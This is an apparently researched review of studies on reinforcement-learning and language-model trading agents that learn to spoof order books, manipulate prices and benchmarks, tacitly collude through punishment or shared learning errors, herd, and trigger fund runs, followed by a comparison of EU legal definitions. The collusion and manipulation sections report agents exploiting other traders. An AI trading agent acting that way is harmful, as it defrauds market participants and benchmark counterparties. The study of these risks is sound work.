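Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a DDPG agent on 500 episodes. It observed only its inventory, the time and the price, and it learned to buy in the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last step. They compared it with a trader who knows the form of the price equation, estimates *θ*, *κ* and *δ* from 500 or 5,000 simulated TWAP orders, and then calculates the best round trip. They also compared it with two strategies that used the true parameters, the best round trip with only two trading speeds and the best one found by a numerical search over all 21 trades.

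The table gives average final cash over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths. An asterisk marks an average significantly above zero at the 5 per cent level. The rows for estimated parameters average 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, so they have no single significance test.

| Strategy | High volatility (0.0168) | Intermediate (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters, numerical search | 48 | 25 | 23* |
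| True parameters, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Parameters estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent | 11 | 5* | 5* |

At intermediate volatility, the learning agent did better than the estimated model even when the model had ten times as much data. At low volatility, 5,000 orders were enough to estimate the parameters fairly accurately, and the model earned more than the agent. Random price movements make the parameters hard to estimate, and a strategy calculated from bad estimates can be very expensive.

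The agent was the only method with a statistically significant profit at intermediate volatility. It earned about a fifth as much as the search with true parameters, but its results varied less. The comparison of data is uneven because the model learned from ordinary orders, while the agent practised the round trips it was later tested on. On a real exchange, the agent's 500 practice episodes would be attempts at manipulation.

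The high volatility is more realistic because Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from Microsoft's share price. No method made a significant profit at that level. Given the average and variability of the agent's gains, it would take about 6,000 round trips to distinguish the average gain from zero. The strategy is therefore a poor way to earn money, but an agent could still distort prices while trying it.

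How much of the strategy the agent discovered is also unclear. The paper gives its reward as *S*ₜ*v*ₜ − *κv*ₜ², which, as written, counts a purchase as income. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first instead of buying. The rules also forced it to end with no inventory. The shape of the strategy, steady trading in one direction followed by one large trade back, may therefore result largely from the reward and the forced final trade. The agent still had to learn to keep its trades small enough to make a profit.

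### When spoofing is a market maker's best policy

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out when a market maker's best policy includes spoofing. Their results apply to any algorithm that finds the best policy, however it is trained.

In each period, the market maker can place a small or large limit order at the best bid or best ask, send a market order, or do nothing. It cancels unfilled limit orders before the next period. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus *αq*², where *q* is its inventory and *α* its aversion to holding inventory. The order book is buy-heavy if the best bid has more than twice the quantity of the best ask, sell-heavy if the best ask has more than twice the quantity of the best bid, and neutral otherwise. Cartea and colleagues count a large order on one side followed by a limit order on the other as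 spoofing.

The benefit comes from how quickly limit orders fill. These are the probabilities that an order in Cisco shares fills within five seconds, estimated from Nasdaq data for April 2023:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at the best bid | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Sell at the best ask | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |

Suppose the market maker holds shares it wants to sell, and the book is sell-heavy. If it offers them for two periods and the book stays sell-heavy, its chance of selling is 13 per cent. If it instead places a large buy order in the first period and this makes the book buy-heavy, its chance of selling in the second period alone is 17.7 per cent. But the buy order has an 18.5 per cent chance of being filled, which would leave the market maker with more shares. The inventory penalty determines whether the risk is worth taking.

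Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is part of the best policy for some values of *α* if the fill probabilities meet certain conditions. Sell orders must fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for buy orders. Sell orders must also fill more often than buy orders in a buy-heavy book and less often in a sell-heavy one. All six stocks they tested met these conditions with periods of five seconds, one second and half a second. A market maker that is more tolerant of inventory spoofs more often, and one with a high enough *α* never spoofs when it has inventory to unwind. A weak inventory penalty can therefore encourage spoofing as well as speculation.

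The market maker sometimes wants its large order to be filled. If a large buy order trades, the market maker can resell the shares quickly in the buy-heavy book that the order created. In an example with Amazon shares, the best policy used a large order only when the market maker preferred it to be filled. García Arenas (2025) develops the same model further in the thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* and calls this manipulation but not spoofing. A detector or law based only on intent to cancel would miss it.

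The Nasdaq check is limited evidence. It shows that real fill probabilities meet the conditions, but no algorithm traded on Nasdaq in the study. Real order books may be buy-heavy because good news has attracted buyers, so a fake order without such news may not have the same effect. The basic model also assumes that a large order always tilts the book. Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that for most of the stocks, the result holds even if the order fairly often fails to tilt the book, but for Cisco and Intel it has to succeed almost every time. A learning algorithm may also miss the best policy, as Wong and Campajola's agents did with a correct reward.

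Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers that first trained separately and then continued learning in the same market. In one test with Cisco's fill probabilities, both started with four units to sell and made a decision every second. After training only separately, they spoofed an average of 14.7 and 12.6 times in 50 periods, and their large orders sometimes cancelled each other out. After they learned together, the one with the higher inventory aversion stopped spoofing, while the other spoofed 13 times. A buy-heavy book helped both, so one could benefit from the other's fake orders without the risk of placing its own. They reached this arrangement without observing each other's inventory.

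### Moving a benchmark

Manipulation can also be profitable when the trades themselves lose money. A financial benchmark is a reference price or rate, often calculated from actual trades, that determines payments on other contracts. Suppose a trader has a contract that pays $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises, and overpays by $600 in buying 20,000 shares at three cents above a fair price. If the purchase raises the benchmark by one cent, the trader gains $9,400 overall, and the other party to the contract loses $10,000.

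In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market with one benchmark manipulator and many zero-intelligence traders who had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator used either a simple strategy or one learned through deep reinforcement learning.

The manipulator earned less from trading but gained much more from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from trading also fell, but their total rose when the manipulator's benchmark profit was included. That total could make the manipulation look beneficial because it leaves out the people on the other side of the benchmark contracts, who pay for the manipulator's profit and may never trade in the market. A developer who measures harm only inside the simulated exchange would miss their losses. The reward also matters, because an agent rewarded only for its trading profit would have no reason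 to move the benchmark.

### A weakness of real markets or of simulated traders?

These agents may have found ways to manipulate real markets, or they may only have learned to manipulate simulated traders and price formulas that are easier to exploit than real markets. The evidence differs between the three kinds of manipulation.

There is strong evidence that spoofing works in real markets. Byrd notes that the US commodities regulator brought and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one settled for $920 million. García Arenas cites a study that used records identifying individual traders on the Korea Exchange and found that spoofing brought substantial extra profits. In theory, spoofing can work even when its victims are not naive. Cartea and colleagues cite a model by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing can persist in equilibrium, meaning that nobody in the model would gain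 by changing their strategy.

The size of the profits in Byrd's market is much less believable. Most of the imbalance traders lost more than $750,000 a day each when they faced the unrestricted learner, but like other ABIDES traders with fixed rules, they never changed their behaviour. The dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to what spoofing would earn on an exchange.

Profits from spoofing also depend on how easy it is to trade. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 traders that used recent orders to choose their prices, a spoofer and a market maker. They varied how far apart the market maker placed its quotes. Spoofing was much less profitable, and did less damage, when plenty of orders were available near the current price. One of their spoofers used reinforcement learning,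 but only to price its genuine sell order. The fake order was built in, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would discover spoofing on its own.

The case for dynamic arbitrage in real markets is weaker. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite many studies in which the immediate impact of individual trades is concave, but their strategy requires the permanent impact to be concave too. Their exponent of 0.1 is also extreme. With an exponent of 0.5, the 20 purchases and final sale in the example would lose about 0.0006. Purchases of about 0.016 units would still make a profit, but only about 0.00001. The model also has no other traders who might notice the steady buying and sell into it. The agent may have only found a flaw in the price formula, but an execution agent trained in a developer's simulator with a similar flaw would learn to manipulate prices.

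Benchmark manipulation depends less on gullible traders, because the manipulator moves the price with real trades and is paid through a separate contract. In the LIBOR scandal, people with such contracts manipulated a benchmark interest rate. But the simulation's zero-intelligence traders do not learn to recognise the manipulator and charge it more when it needs to buy, so the simulation may understate the manipulator's costs.

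Letting the victims learn would help to separate the two explanations. Byrd's imbalance traders, for example, could learn to ignore orders that usually disappear, or to stop trading after heavy losses. If the agent still profited from spoofing, naive opponents would be a less likely explanation. None of these experiments included that test or a learning agent trading in a live market.

An agent trained among naive traders can learn to place large orders and then cancel them. If its policy is fixed, it will keep doing this on a real exchange after the tactic stops being profitable. The fake orders could still mislead some traders there, and the agent's owner could face an investigation even if the strategy lost money.

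## Agents that learn to collude or to move together

Trading agents can earn more by competing less with one another. They are tacitly colluding if they sustain profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning agents learn to do this on their own.

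### Informed traders in a simulated market

In each period of the simulated market, a new asset trades and then expires, like an option on its last day. Four kinds of participant trade it:

- **Informed speculators**, at least two, know exactly what the asset will pay.
- **Noise traders** buy or sell at random.
- **Information-insensitive investors**, such as pension funds hedging a risk, buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. They ignore news about this period's asset.
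- **A market maker** observes the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which part. It sets a price that keeps both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

A speculator that buys *x* units of an asset worth *v* at price *p* earns (*v* − *p*)*x*. Large orders push the price towards *v*, which reduces every speculator's profit per unit.

Dou and colleagues replace each speculator with a Q-learning program. Before it trades, each program observes the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but never another trader's orders. All the programs use the same algorithm with the same settings.

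To see what speculators could gain by trading less, suppose two of them trade an asset worth 1 more than average, and each unit bought raises the price by 0.47. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studies a simpler version of this market and gives the order sizes for competition and for a cartel. The rest follows by arithmetic, with noise orders at their average of zero.

| Behaviour | Orders | Price rise | Profits |
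|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 each | 0.67 | 0.236 each |
| Cartel | 0.53 each | 0.50 | 0.265 each |
| One trader cheats on the cartel | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.625 | 0.298 and 0.199 |

Under competition, neither trader can gain by changing its own order. A cartel earns 12.5 per cent more, but each member could earn even more by trading more aggressively while the other holds back.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by

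*Δ* = (*π* − *π*ₙ) / (*π*ₘ − *π*ₙ)

where *π* is the speculators' average profit, *π*ₙ the competitive profit and *π*ₘ the cartel's. Competition scores 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1. A profit of 0.25 in the example would score about 0.5.

The learning speculators earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings. They did so in one of two ways, depending on the market.

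### Collusion through the threat of punishment

In the example, a trader that cheats for one period gains 0.033. If the other trader responds by trading competitively, the cheater earns 0.236 a period instead of 0.265. Two periods of this cost the cheater 0.059, so cheating is unprofitable if punishment is certain and the trader values future profits almost as much as current ones.

The traders cannot observe cheating directly, but they can compare the last price with the last value. In the theoretical model, they trade cautiously until the price moves further than it would if they were all trading cautiously. They then trade competitively for some time before returning to cautious trading. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

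It works only if cheating can be distinguished from noise. In the example, cheating raises the price by an extra 0.125. If the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1, they move the price by about 0.47 in a typical period, so nobody could identify cheating from one price. If their standard deviation is 0.1 and the price impact stays the same, they move the price by only 0.047, and cheating becomes detectable.

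In an efficient market, though, price impact rises as noise falls, because more of the total order comes from informed traders and the market maker moves the price further for each unit. The speculators respond by sending smaller orders. Tran and Yu show that these changes cancel out exactly in their market, which has no information-insensitive investors. With a tenth of the noise, orders are a tenth of the size and the price impact is ten times as large, so cheating is as hard to detect as before.

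Information-insensitive investors break this link when there are many of them, because their demand then largely determines the price impact, whatever the amount of noise trading. They also keep the price away from the best estimate of the asset's value, which makes the market less efficient. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion requires both many such investors and little noise trading.

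The Q-learning programs found a similar strategy in these conditions, without any knowledge of the theory. Dou and colleagues explain how:

1. Early in training, the other programs act mostly at random, and aggressive orders earn the most.
2. As random exploration declines, all the programs trade aggressively. Prices then respond strongly to news, and the estimated value of aggressive orders falls.
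3. Occasional exploration reveals that cautious orders earn more after periods in which the price moved only moderately.
4. The programs become cautious after such periods. Their caution keeps the next price movement moderate, which maintains the pattern.
5. After a strong price movement, aggressive orders still have the highest estimated value, so all the programs return to them.

The last step works as a punishment, although no program chose it in order to deter the others.

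### Collusion through a shared learning error

In markets with more noise or more efficient prices, the speculators learned to undervalue aggressive orders rather than to punish, and they still earned more than the competitive profit.

Suppose an aggressive order earns either 16 or −10, depending on the noise traders, for an average of 3. A cautious order earns 2.5. The program starts with the correct estimates and ignores future periods, and its learning rate is 0.1. After one bad result, the estimate for the aggressive order becomes

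3 + 0.1 × (−10 − 3) = 1.7

This estimate is below 2.5, so the program switches to cautious orders and rarely collects the evidence that would correct it. After a good result, the estimate rises to 4.3. The program then keeps sending aggressive orders, and later results bring the estimate back down, so only the pessimistic error lasts. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. They describe the resulting collusion as "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy.

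With a learning rate of 0.01, the same bad result would lower the estimate only to 2.87, and the program would keep placing aggressive orders. In an earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues, from March 2025, collusive profits of this kind rose when the programs gave more weight to recent results.

A lone trader with this bias would lose money by it. When every speculator has it, they all trade less and each earns more. The two mechanisms respond differently to the market:

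| | Threat of punishment | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | Little noise and inefficient prices | Much noise or efficient prices |
| Less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profits | More collusion | Little effect |
| Fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

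### Effects on the market

Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the informed orders divided by the variance of the noise orders. If both the noise and the asset's value have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio in the example is 2.0 under competition and 1.1 under a cartel. The gap between the average price and the asset's true value also grows, from 0.33 to 0.50. Liquidity is lower in that an extra order from noise traders changes the market maker's inventory by more.

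When prices become less informative, people outside the market who use them to make decisions are affected too. But the size of these effects can't be used to predict their size on a real exchange, because the traders who lose follow fixed rules, like those in ABIDES. Dou and colleagues present the experiment as a qualitative proof of concept.

### Testing for punishment

High profits alone do not show how traders sustain them, so Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period. Both versions used the same random numbers, as in the paired ABIDES runs, which isolated the effect of the cheating. They applied this test to Q-learning programs in a trading market and in a well-known pricing game where two firms repeatedly set prices for similar products.

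| Market | Profit index (*Δ*) | Response to the cheat | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing game | 0.86 | Price cut 1.3 times as large as the cheat's | No |
| Trading, ordinary noise | 0.46 | None | Yes |
| Trading, a tenth of the noise | 0.28 | More aggressive orders | Yes |

Q-learning can therefore learn to punish, as it did in the pricing game. In the trading market with ordinary noise, the programs had cut their trading 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, yet a program that cheated gained 23 per cent of one period's competitive profit and drew no response. Programs that ignored future profits traded even less, although the threat of later punishment could not influence them. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the estimates for orders the programs had not sent. These results strongly support the over-pruning explanation.

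The evidence that trading agents punish cheating is weaker. At low noise, the other trader responded to cheating, but not enough to make it unprofitable. This may be an unfair test, because Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, and Dou and colleagues predict that punishment fails without them.

### Objections and replies

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which to him means a secret agreement with a suggestion of wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour instead of intent. Under their definition, the traders must earn more than the competitive profit, and each must be able to gain for a while by deviating at the others' expense. Tran and Yu's stricter definition requires punishment, which would exclude the learning error.

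The cause of the behavior matters more than its name, because different causes need different remedies. Better exploration could remove a learning error, but it might also help agents discover a punishment strategy.

Q-learning is also slow. The programs in Tran and Yu's study trained for millions of periods. On a US stock exchange, a million periods would take about two months at one decision a second, or about ten years at one decision a minute. At the slower rate, the market would change long before the agents settled on a strategy.

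Firms can avoid the delay by training in a simulator, but then the learned behaviour has to carry over to a real market with different opponents. Tran and Yu's experiments with small language models in the pricing game suggest that it often does not. A model trained against a rival that regularly undercut it learned to copy the rival's last price. Two copies of the trained model then played each other. In four of nine training runs, the copies kept prices high and a 10 per cent price cut lost money. In two others, they undercut each other until the high prices collapsed. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, which should make no difference to a sound strategy, two of the seven pairs that had kept prices high stopped doing so. The same happened to all three pairs trained with PPO.

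The model never learned by itself to start the price war that would have deterred the rival. When Tran and Yu forced it to start such price wars during training, it learned to do so, but in three of four runs this strategy also failed to generalise, and the model used it only in situations similar to those where it had been forced to. These pricing experiments used small models and few runs, so they show that learned collusion can be fragile but do not establish how often it would fail among trading agents.

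Differences between the traders may also prevent collusion. Dou and colleagues gave every speculator the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps both mechanisms, though neither strictly requires it. Tran and Yu cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when they differed from one another. Tran and Yu also cite work by Deng and colleagues in which deep reinforcement learning agents set prices closer to the competitive level than simpler learners did.

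Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms may build on the same underlying models, as many online retailers already buy pricing software from the same supplier. They also argue that no firm would want a better algorithm, because its rivals would then upgrade too, until nobody made much profit.

The first reply is plausible, but the second is weak. If the restraint comes from a learning error, nobody punishes a firm that upgrades, and it keeps the extra profit until its rivals catch up. Each firm therefore has a reason to upgrade, even if all would be better off holding back. The second reply holds only if the firms' owners can resist this temptation, which is itself a form of collusion.

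All of this evidence comes from simulations. Dou and colleagues cite a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that machines in high-frequency trading already cooperate without human input, but their own experiments used only simulated traders.

### Agents that plan a price path

In the first experiment, each asset expired after one period, so a speculator could not buy now and sell later at a higher price. Later work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji removes that limit. Knowledge at Wharton publicised it in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026). The paper appears to be *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, although Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, dates it to 2025.

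Its market contains a few informed speculators, trend followers who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against mispricing. The speculators can profit by buying aggressively together to start a bubble, then selling together to the trend followers. They can also do the reverse and profit from a price that has fallen too far.

Suppose an asset is worth 100. Two speculators buy at an average price of 102 and push the price to 104. Trend followers then buy and push it to 108. If the speculators sell at an average of 105, they gain 3 per unit, and the trend followers are left with an overpriced asset. One speculator might not move the price enough to attract trend followers. With two, each can gain by selling just before the other, so the scheme depends on both waiting to sell.

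In the first experiment the colluding speculators traded less to preserve their advantage, while here they trade heavily to create a trend. According to Goldstein, simple "reactive" Q-learning is not enough for this, and the agents use a method he calls AI planning or coupled Q-learning. They anticipate how their current trades will affect later prices, and learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them.

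The scheme resembles the price manipulation that single agents learned, and it raises the same doubt because its victims never learn from their losses. The profit would also shrink if arbitrageurs had more capital.

### Herding without collusion

Agents can also herd without affecting one another's decisions, when similar models receive similar data and react alike. The Next Web (2026) reported a warning about financial stability from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, and described how AI agents with the same objectives could all sell during the same decline, faster than any human crowd.

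The effect on total trading can be large. Suppose 100 agents each trade an amount with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' trades, their combined order has a standard deviation of

1,000 × √(100 + 9,900*ρ*)

With independent trades (*ρ* = 0), this is 10,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 55,000.

Collusion raises the traders' profits, while herding usually lowers them because everyone sells at the same bad price. A test like Tran and Yu's can distinguish the two by checking for retaliation. If one agent is forced to trade differently, a colluding agent retaliates, while a herding agent changes its behaviour only as far as the new price or other market data affect its own forecast. Over-pruning raises profits as collusion does, but it comes from a flaw that the agents share.

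### A run on a simulated fund

The same kind of learning error can also hurt the agents that share it. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated mutual fund investors who decide whether to redeem their shares early. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, so staying becomes less attractive when others leave. The paper compares Q-learning investors with investors based on large language models.

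| Situation | Economic theory | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors know the fund's prospects | All redeem if prospects are weak and stay if they are strong; either can happen in between | Switch together at a sharp threshold | Follow theory at the extremes, but only some redeem in between |
| The fund may also default | No change if the expected return is the same | Redeem too often, even when staying pays more | No change |
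| Each investor has a slightly different private estimate | Redeem below a certain estimate | Some keep redeeming | Redeem close to the predicted threshold |

Anand and colleagues attribute the excessive redemptions to the "hot stove effect", named after someone who touches a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves. Suppose staying is worth 1.1 on average and redeeming is worth 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one default that pays nothing lowers the estimated value of staying from 1.1 to 0.99, and the investor begins to redeem. Its redemptions make staying less profitable for the others, who learn to redeem as well. They compare the result to a bank run in the ECB's research bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

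Anand and colleagues point out that Dou and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Avoiding the risky action raised the agents' joint profit in the trading market but destroyed value for everyone in the fund. The run is more than simple herding because the investors' payoffs also depend on one another, but none of them gains from it.

The language-model results also complicate the warning about similar models, because using the same model doesn't guarantee the same action. When the fund's prospects were neither weak nor strong, models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed. The private estimates made the models more consistent by giving them a common way to reason about one another.

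The experiment is a stylised game and does not model a particular fund. Real investors could limit the Q-learning problem with more exploration or a lower learning rate, but this would slow adaptation.

### Three agent types on cryptocurrency data

Developers can also build herding into the reward. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) defined three types of agent by their reward functions and trained each with a deep Q-network and a policy-gradient method. They used hourly prices of three crypto-assets, AAVE, ETC and SUI, from March 2024 to February 2026. Each agent could put none, half or all of its money into one asset. The basic reward was the return after costs, divided by recent volatility, with a penalty for holding the asset during a crash.

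| Agent type | Change to the reward | Hours with a loss above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Extra penalties for volatility and turnover | A moderate number |
| Manipulator | Bonus for turnover, with a short time horizon | Fewest, but the longest spells |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for following recent price movements | Most, but in short spells |

The herd-follower's bonus is *κ* × sign(recent price change) × (*e* − 0.5), where *e* is the fraction invested and *κ* sets the strength. After a price rise, being fully invested adds *κ*/2 to the reward and holding only cash subtracts *κ*/2. The agent follows trends because the bonus rewards it for doing so, and the study therefore does not show that herding emerges by itself.

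Aldridge and colleagues call their study a pilot, and the evidence is thin. They judged the patterns by eye, using about 1,750 hours of data per asset. They say in one place that they averaged over five training runs, and in another that they used a single run per setting. On AAVE and SUI, the rational policy-gradient agent stopped investing.

The count of bad hours also depends heavily on how much an agent invests, since an agent with half its money in the asset loses 2 per cent only if the price falls by 4 per cent. The length of the bad spells is unreliable too, because the charts count bad hours over the previous 24 hours and a single one stays visible for a day.

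Most importantly, the agents trained separately and their trades did not affect prices, so the manipulator could not manipulate the market and no herd could form. The pilot therefore cannot support its recommendation that regulators target particular types of behaviour instead of limiting volatility or turnover in general. A companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), examines these reward functions in a market where the agents' trades move prices.

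## What separates a trading script from an autonomous agent

The literature uses "agent" for very different programs, from a momentum trader in ABIDES that follows one handwritten rule to a language model that writes its own strategies. A trading script responds to each market condition in a way that a person specified in advance. An autonomous trading agent chooses how to trade in pursuit of an objective, within limits that people set. Many systems fit neither description fully, because a program can be autonomous in one respect and not in another.

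Popular usage of "agentic" doesn't help much. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) combines five abilities in its definition, describing agentic AI as able to plan, make decisions, carry out tasks, learn and adapt towards set goals. Aldridge uses the word for software built on large language models that trades with little or no human involvement. By that definition, a reinforcement learning program that prices thousands of orders a day without a language model would not count.

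### Six questions about a trading program

It is more useful to start with who wrote the behaviour. In a script, a person did. In reinforcement learning, a person chooses the states, actions and reward, and training fills in the rest. Authorship can also vary within one program. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* is a commentary by a hydrologist whose platform trades contracts that pay out if some event happens. A language model estimates the probability *p* of the event, and a textbook formula, the Kelly criterion, sets the size of the bet. For a contract that costs *c* and pays $1, the formula stakes this fraction of the capital:

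(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

At a price of 40 cents, an estimate of 50 per cent leads to a stake of about 17 per cent of the account, and an estimate of 45 per cent leads to half that. Nobody wrote the rule that produces the estimate, although anyone can check the formula that turns it into a stake. The formula is just as predictable even though an AI coding tool wrote the platform's code.

Another difference is whether the behaviour keeps changing after deployment. If a firm retrains a policy every night and freezes it every morning, the policy changes about 250 times a year, but the firm can test each version before using it. If the policy instead updates itself after every trade, it is always running a version that nobody has tested.

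The actions a program can take, the markets it can trade in and the amount of money it can use can matter more than how it learned. Byrd's learner spoofed when it had all six actions, but the restricted version lacked the actions needed to spoof.

Programs also differ in whether they set their own subgoals. An execution agent told to buy 20,000 shares can learn to wait for a narrow spread, but it can't decide to read company news or trade another stock. A language-model agent told to make money can choose a sector, gather data, write a strategy and test it. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, an apparently promotional article, describes a research system like this at the investment firm Man Group. One component proposes ideas, another writes the code, and a third evaluates the results.

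Agents also differ in how often a person approves their decisions. Anand and Bautzer report in *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques* that AI agents at the Swiss bank UBS can carry out a trade once a financial adviser has decided on it with the client. Hafsi and Vittori's agent made up to 1,800 decisions on a single instruction.

Finally, programs differ in whether anyone can predict their response to a new state. One version of Nevmyvaka and colleagues' policy has only 64 combinations of time and inventory, so a person can read all of it. A policy with ten inputs, each rounded to ten levels, has 10 billion possible states. A computer that tests a million states a second could check them all in under three hours, but it would need about three million years if the policy had 20 such inputs.

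A script's author can read the rules to work out how the script would respond to a state that has never occurred. The script's effect on the market is harder to predict because it also depends on how other traders respond.

### Five systems compared

| Question | Even schedule | Rule-based market maker | Frozen learned policy | Policy that keeps learning | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
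| Who wrote the behaviour? | A person | A person, perhaps with settings estimated from data | Training, within a person's choice of states, actions and reward | The same, plus live experience | The model, following a person's instructions |
| Does it change after deployment? | No | Only if someone edits it | Only if someone retrains it | Yes | Yes, when it rewrites its strategy |
| What can it do? | Trade one quantity of one asset | Quote in chosen assets, up to a limit | Take the actions it trained with | The same | Use any account or tool it has access to |
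| Does it set subgoals? | No | No | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Yes |
| When does a person approve? | Once per large order | At launch and when settings change | Once per large order, or at launch | The same, perhaps also before updates | Anywhere from every trade to never |
| Can anyone predict its response to a new state? | Yes | Yes, by reading the rules | By running it on that state | Only for the current version | Poorly |

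The systems in this table differ in more than one way, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from script to agent. The schedule and the market maker differ mainly in what they are allowed to do, while the two learned policies differ mainly in whether they change. The last column depends most on the firm, which can use the same language model to draft a memo for a trader or to control the account.

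### How far a frozen policy resembles a script

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed formula. The same inputs give the same action, or the same probabilities if the policy samples its actions at random. A firm can store the exact version, replay yesterday's data through it, and test it the same way as a handwritten program. The policy also can't learn new behavior from live trading.

When a script goes wrong, a developer can compare its behaviour with what its programmer intended for that situation. A learned policy has a reward function, but nobody decided in advance what it should do in each state. A reviewer who read the list of actions in Byrd's experiment would have found no instruction to spoof. Freezing a policy doesn't make it reliable in conditions it wasn't trained on. Gufler and colleagues' trained traders misread a temporary rise in supply because their training had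 never included one.

"Frozen" also refers only to the network's weights. An agent with frozen weights can still adjust its trading partway through an order if it observes the prices it has paid. A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it trades, but it can replace its whole strategy by writing new code. A rule based only on whether the weights change would therefore group the most autonomous of the five systems with the frozen policy.

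### Two definitions in EU law

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, defines algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39) as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These are parameters such as whether to initiate the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, process orders without determining any trading parameter, confirm orders, or process completed trades.

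Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and *may* adapt after deployment. The word "may" means that a system that never adapts can still qualify. The system must also, for explicit or implicit objectives, infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12 excludes systems that execute operations automatically using "rules defined solely by natural persons".

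The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on this definition, which are not legally binding, list reinforcement learning among the techniques that enable a system to infer. They exclude four kinds of simpler software: established methods of mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics, and simple prediction, such as a program that always forecasts a share's historical average price.

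| System | Algorithmic trading under MiFID II? | AI system under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Even schedule | Yes, if the program sets the time and size of each order | No |
| Rule-based market maker | Yes | Usually not |
| Frozen learned policy | Yes | Yes |
| Policy that keeps learning | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Yes if it sends orders itself, no if it only advises a person who sets them | Yes |

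The rule-based market maker is the hardest case to classify under the AI Act. It generally falls outside the Act if a person wrote every rule, such as "lower both quotes by a cent for each 1,000 shares held". Estimating a few settings from data does not necessarily bring it under the Act, since the guidelines also exclude established methods such as linear regression. But handwritten rules do not guarantee an exclusion, because the guidelines count some systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts as AI.

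The AI Act's test also depends on where a program's rules came from. Suppose a developer prints the 64 entries of a learned execution policy and types them into an ordinary program. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but its rules came from training, so they were not defined solely by a person.

Neither definition separates the frozen policy from the one that keeps learning. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565 explains limited human intervention as a system making decisions "according to pre-determined parameters", so a lawyer might argue that a program that rewrites its own parameters doesn't fit. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would exempt the most changeable systems from rules that cover a simple schedule.

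The MiFID II answers in the table assume that the program trades financial instruments. Bitcoin itself is generally not one, so a program that only buys and sells bitcoin falls outside the MiFID II definition however it works. A program that counts as an AI system is not automatically high-risk under the AI Act.

### How much authority firms have handed over

The best official figures come from the UK, where in October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 105 of the 196 firms that responded completed the full survey, and 80 per cent of those had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports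 that 46 per cent of firms used agents that act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent, or about two of the 105, used agents with broad autonomy. The results are self-reported and describe only the firms that took part.

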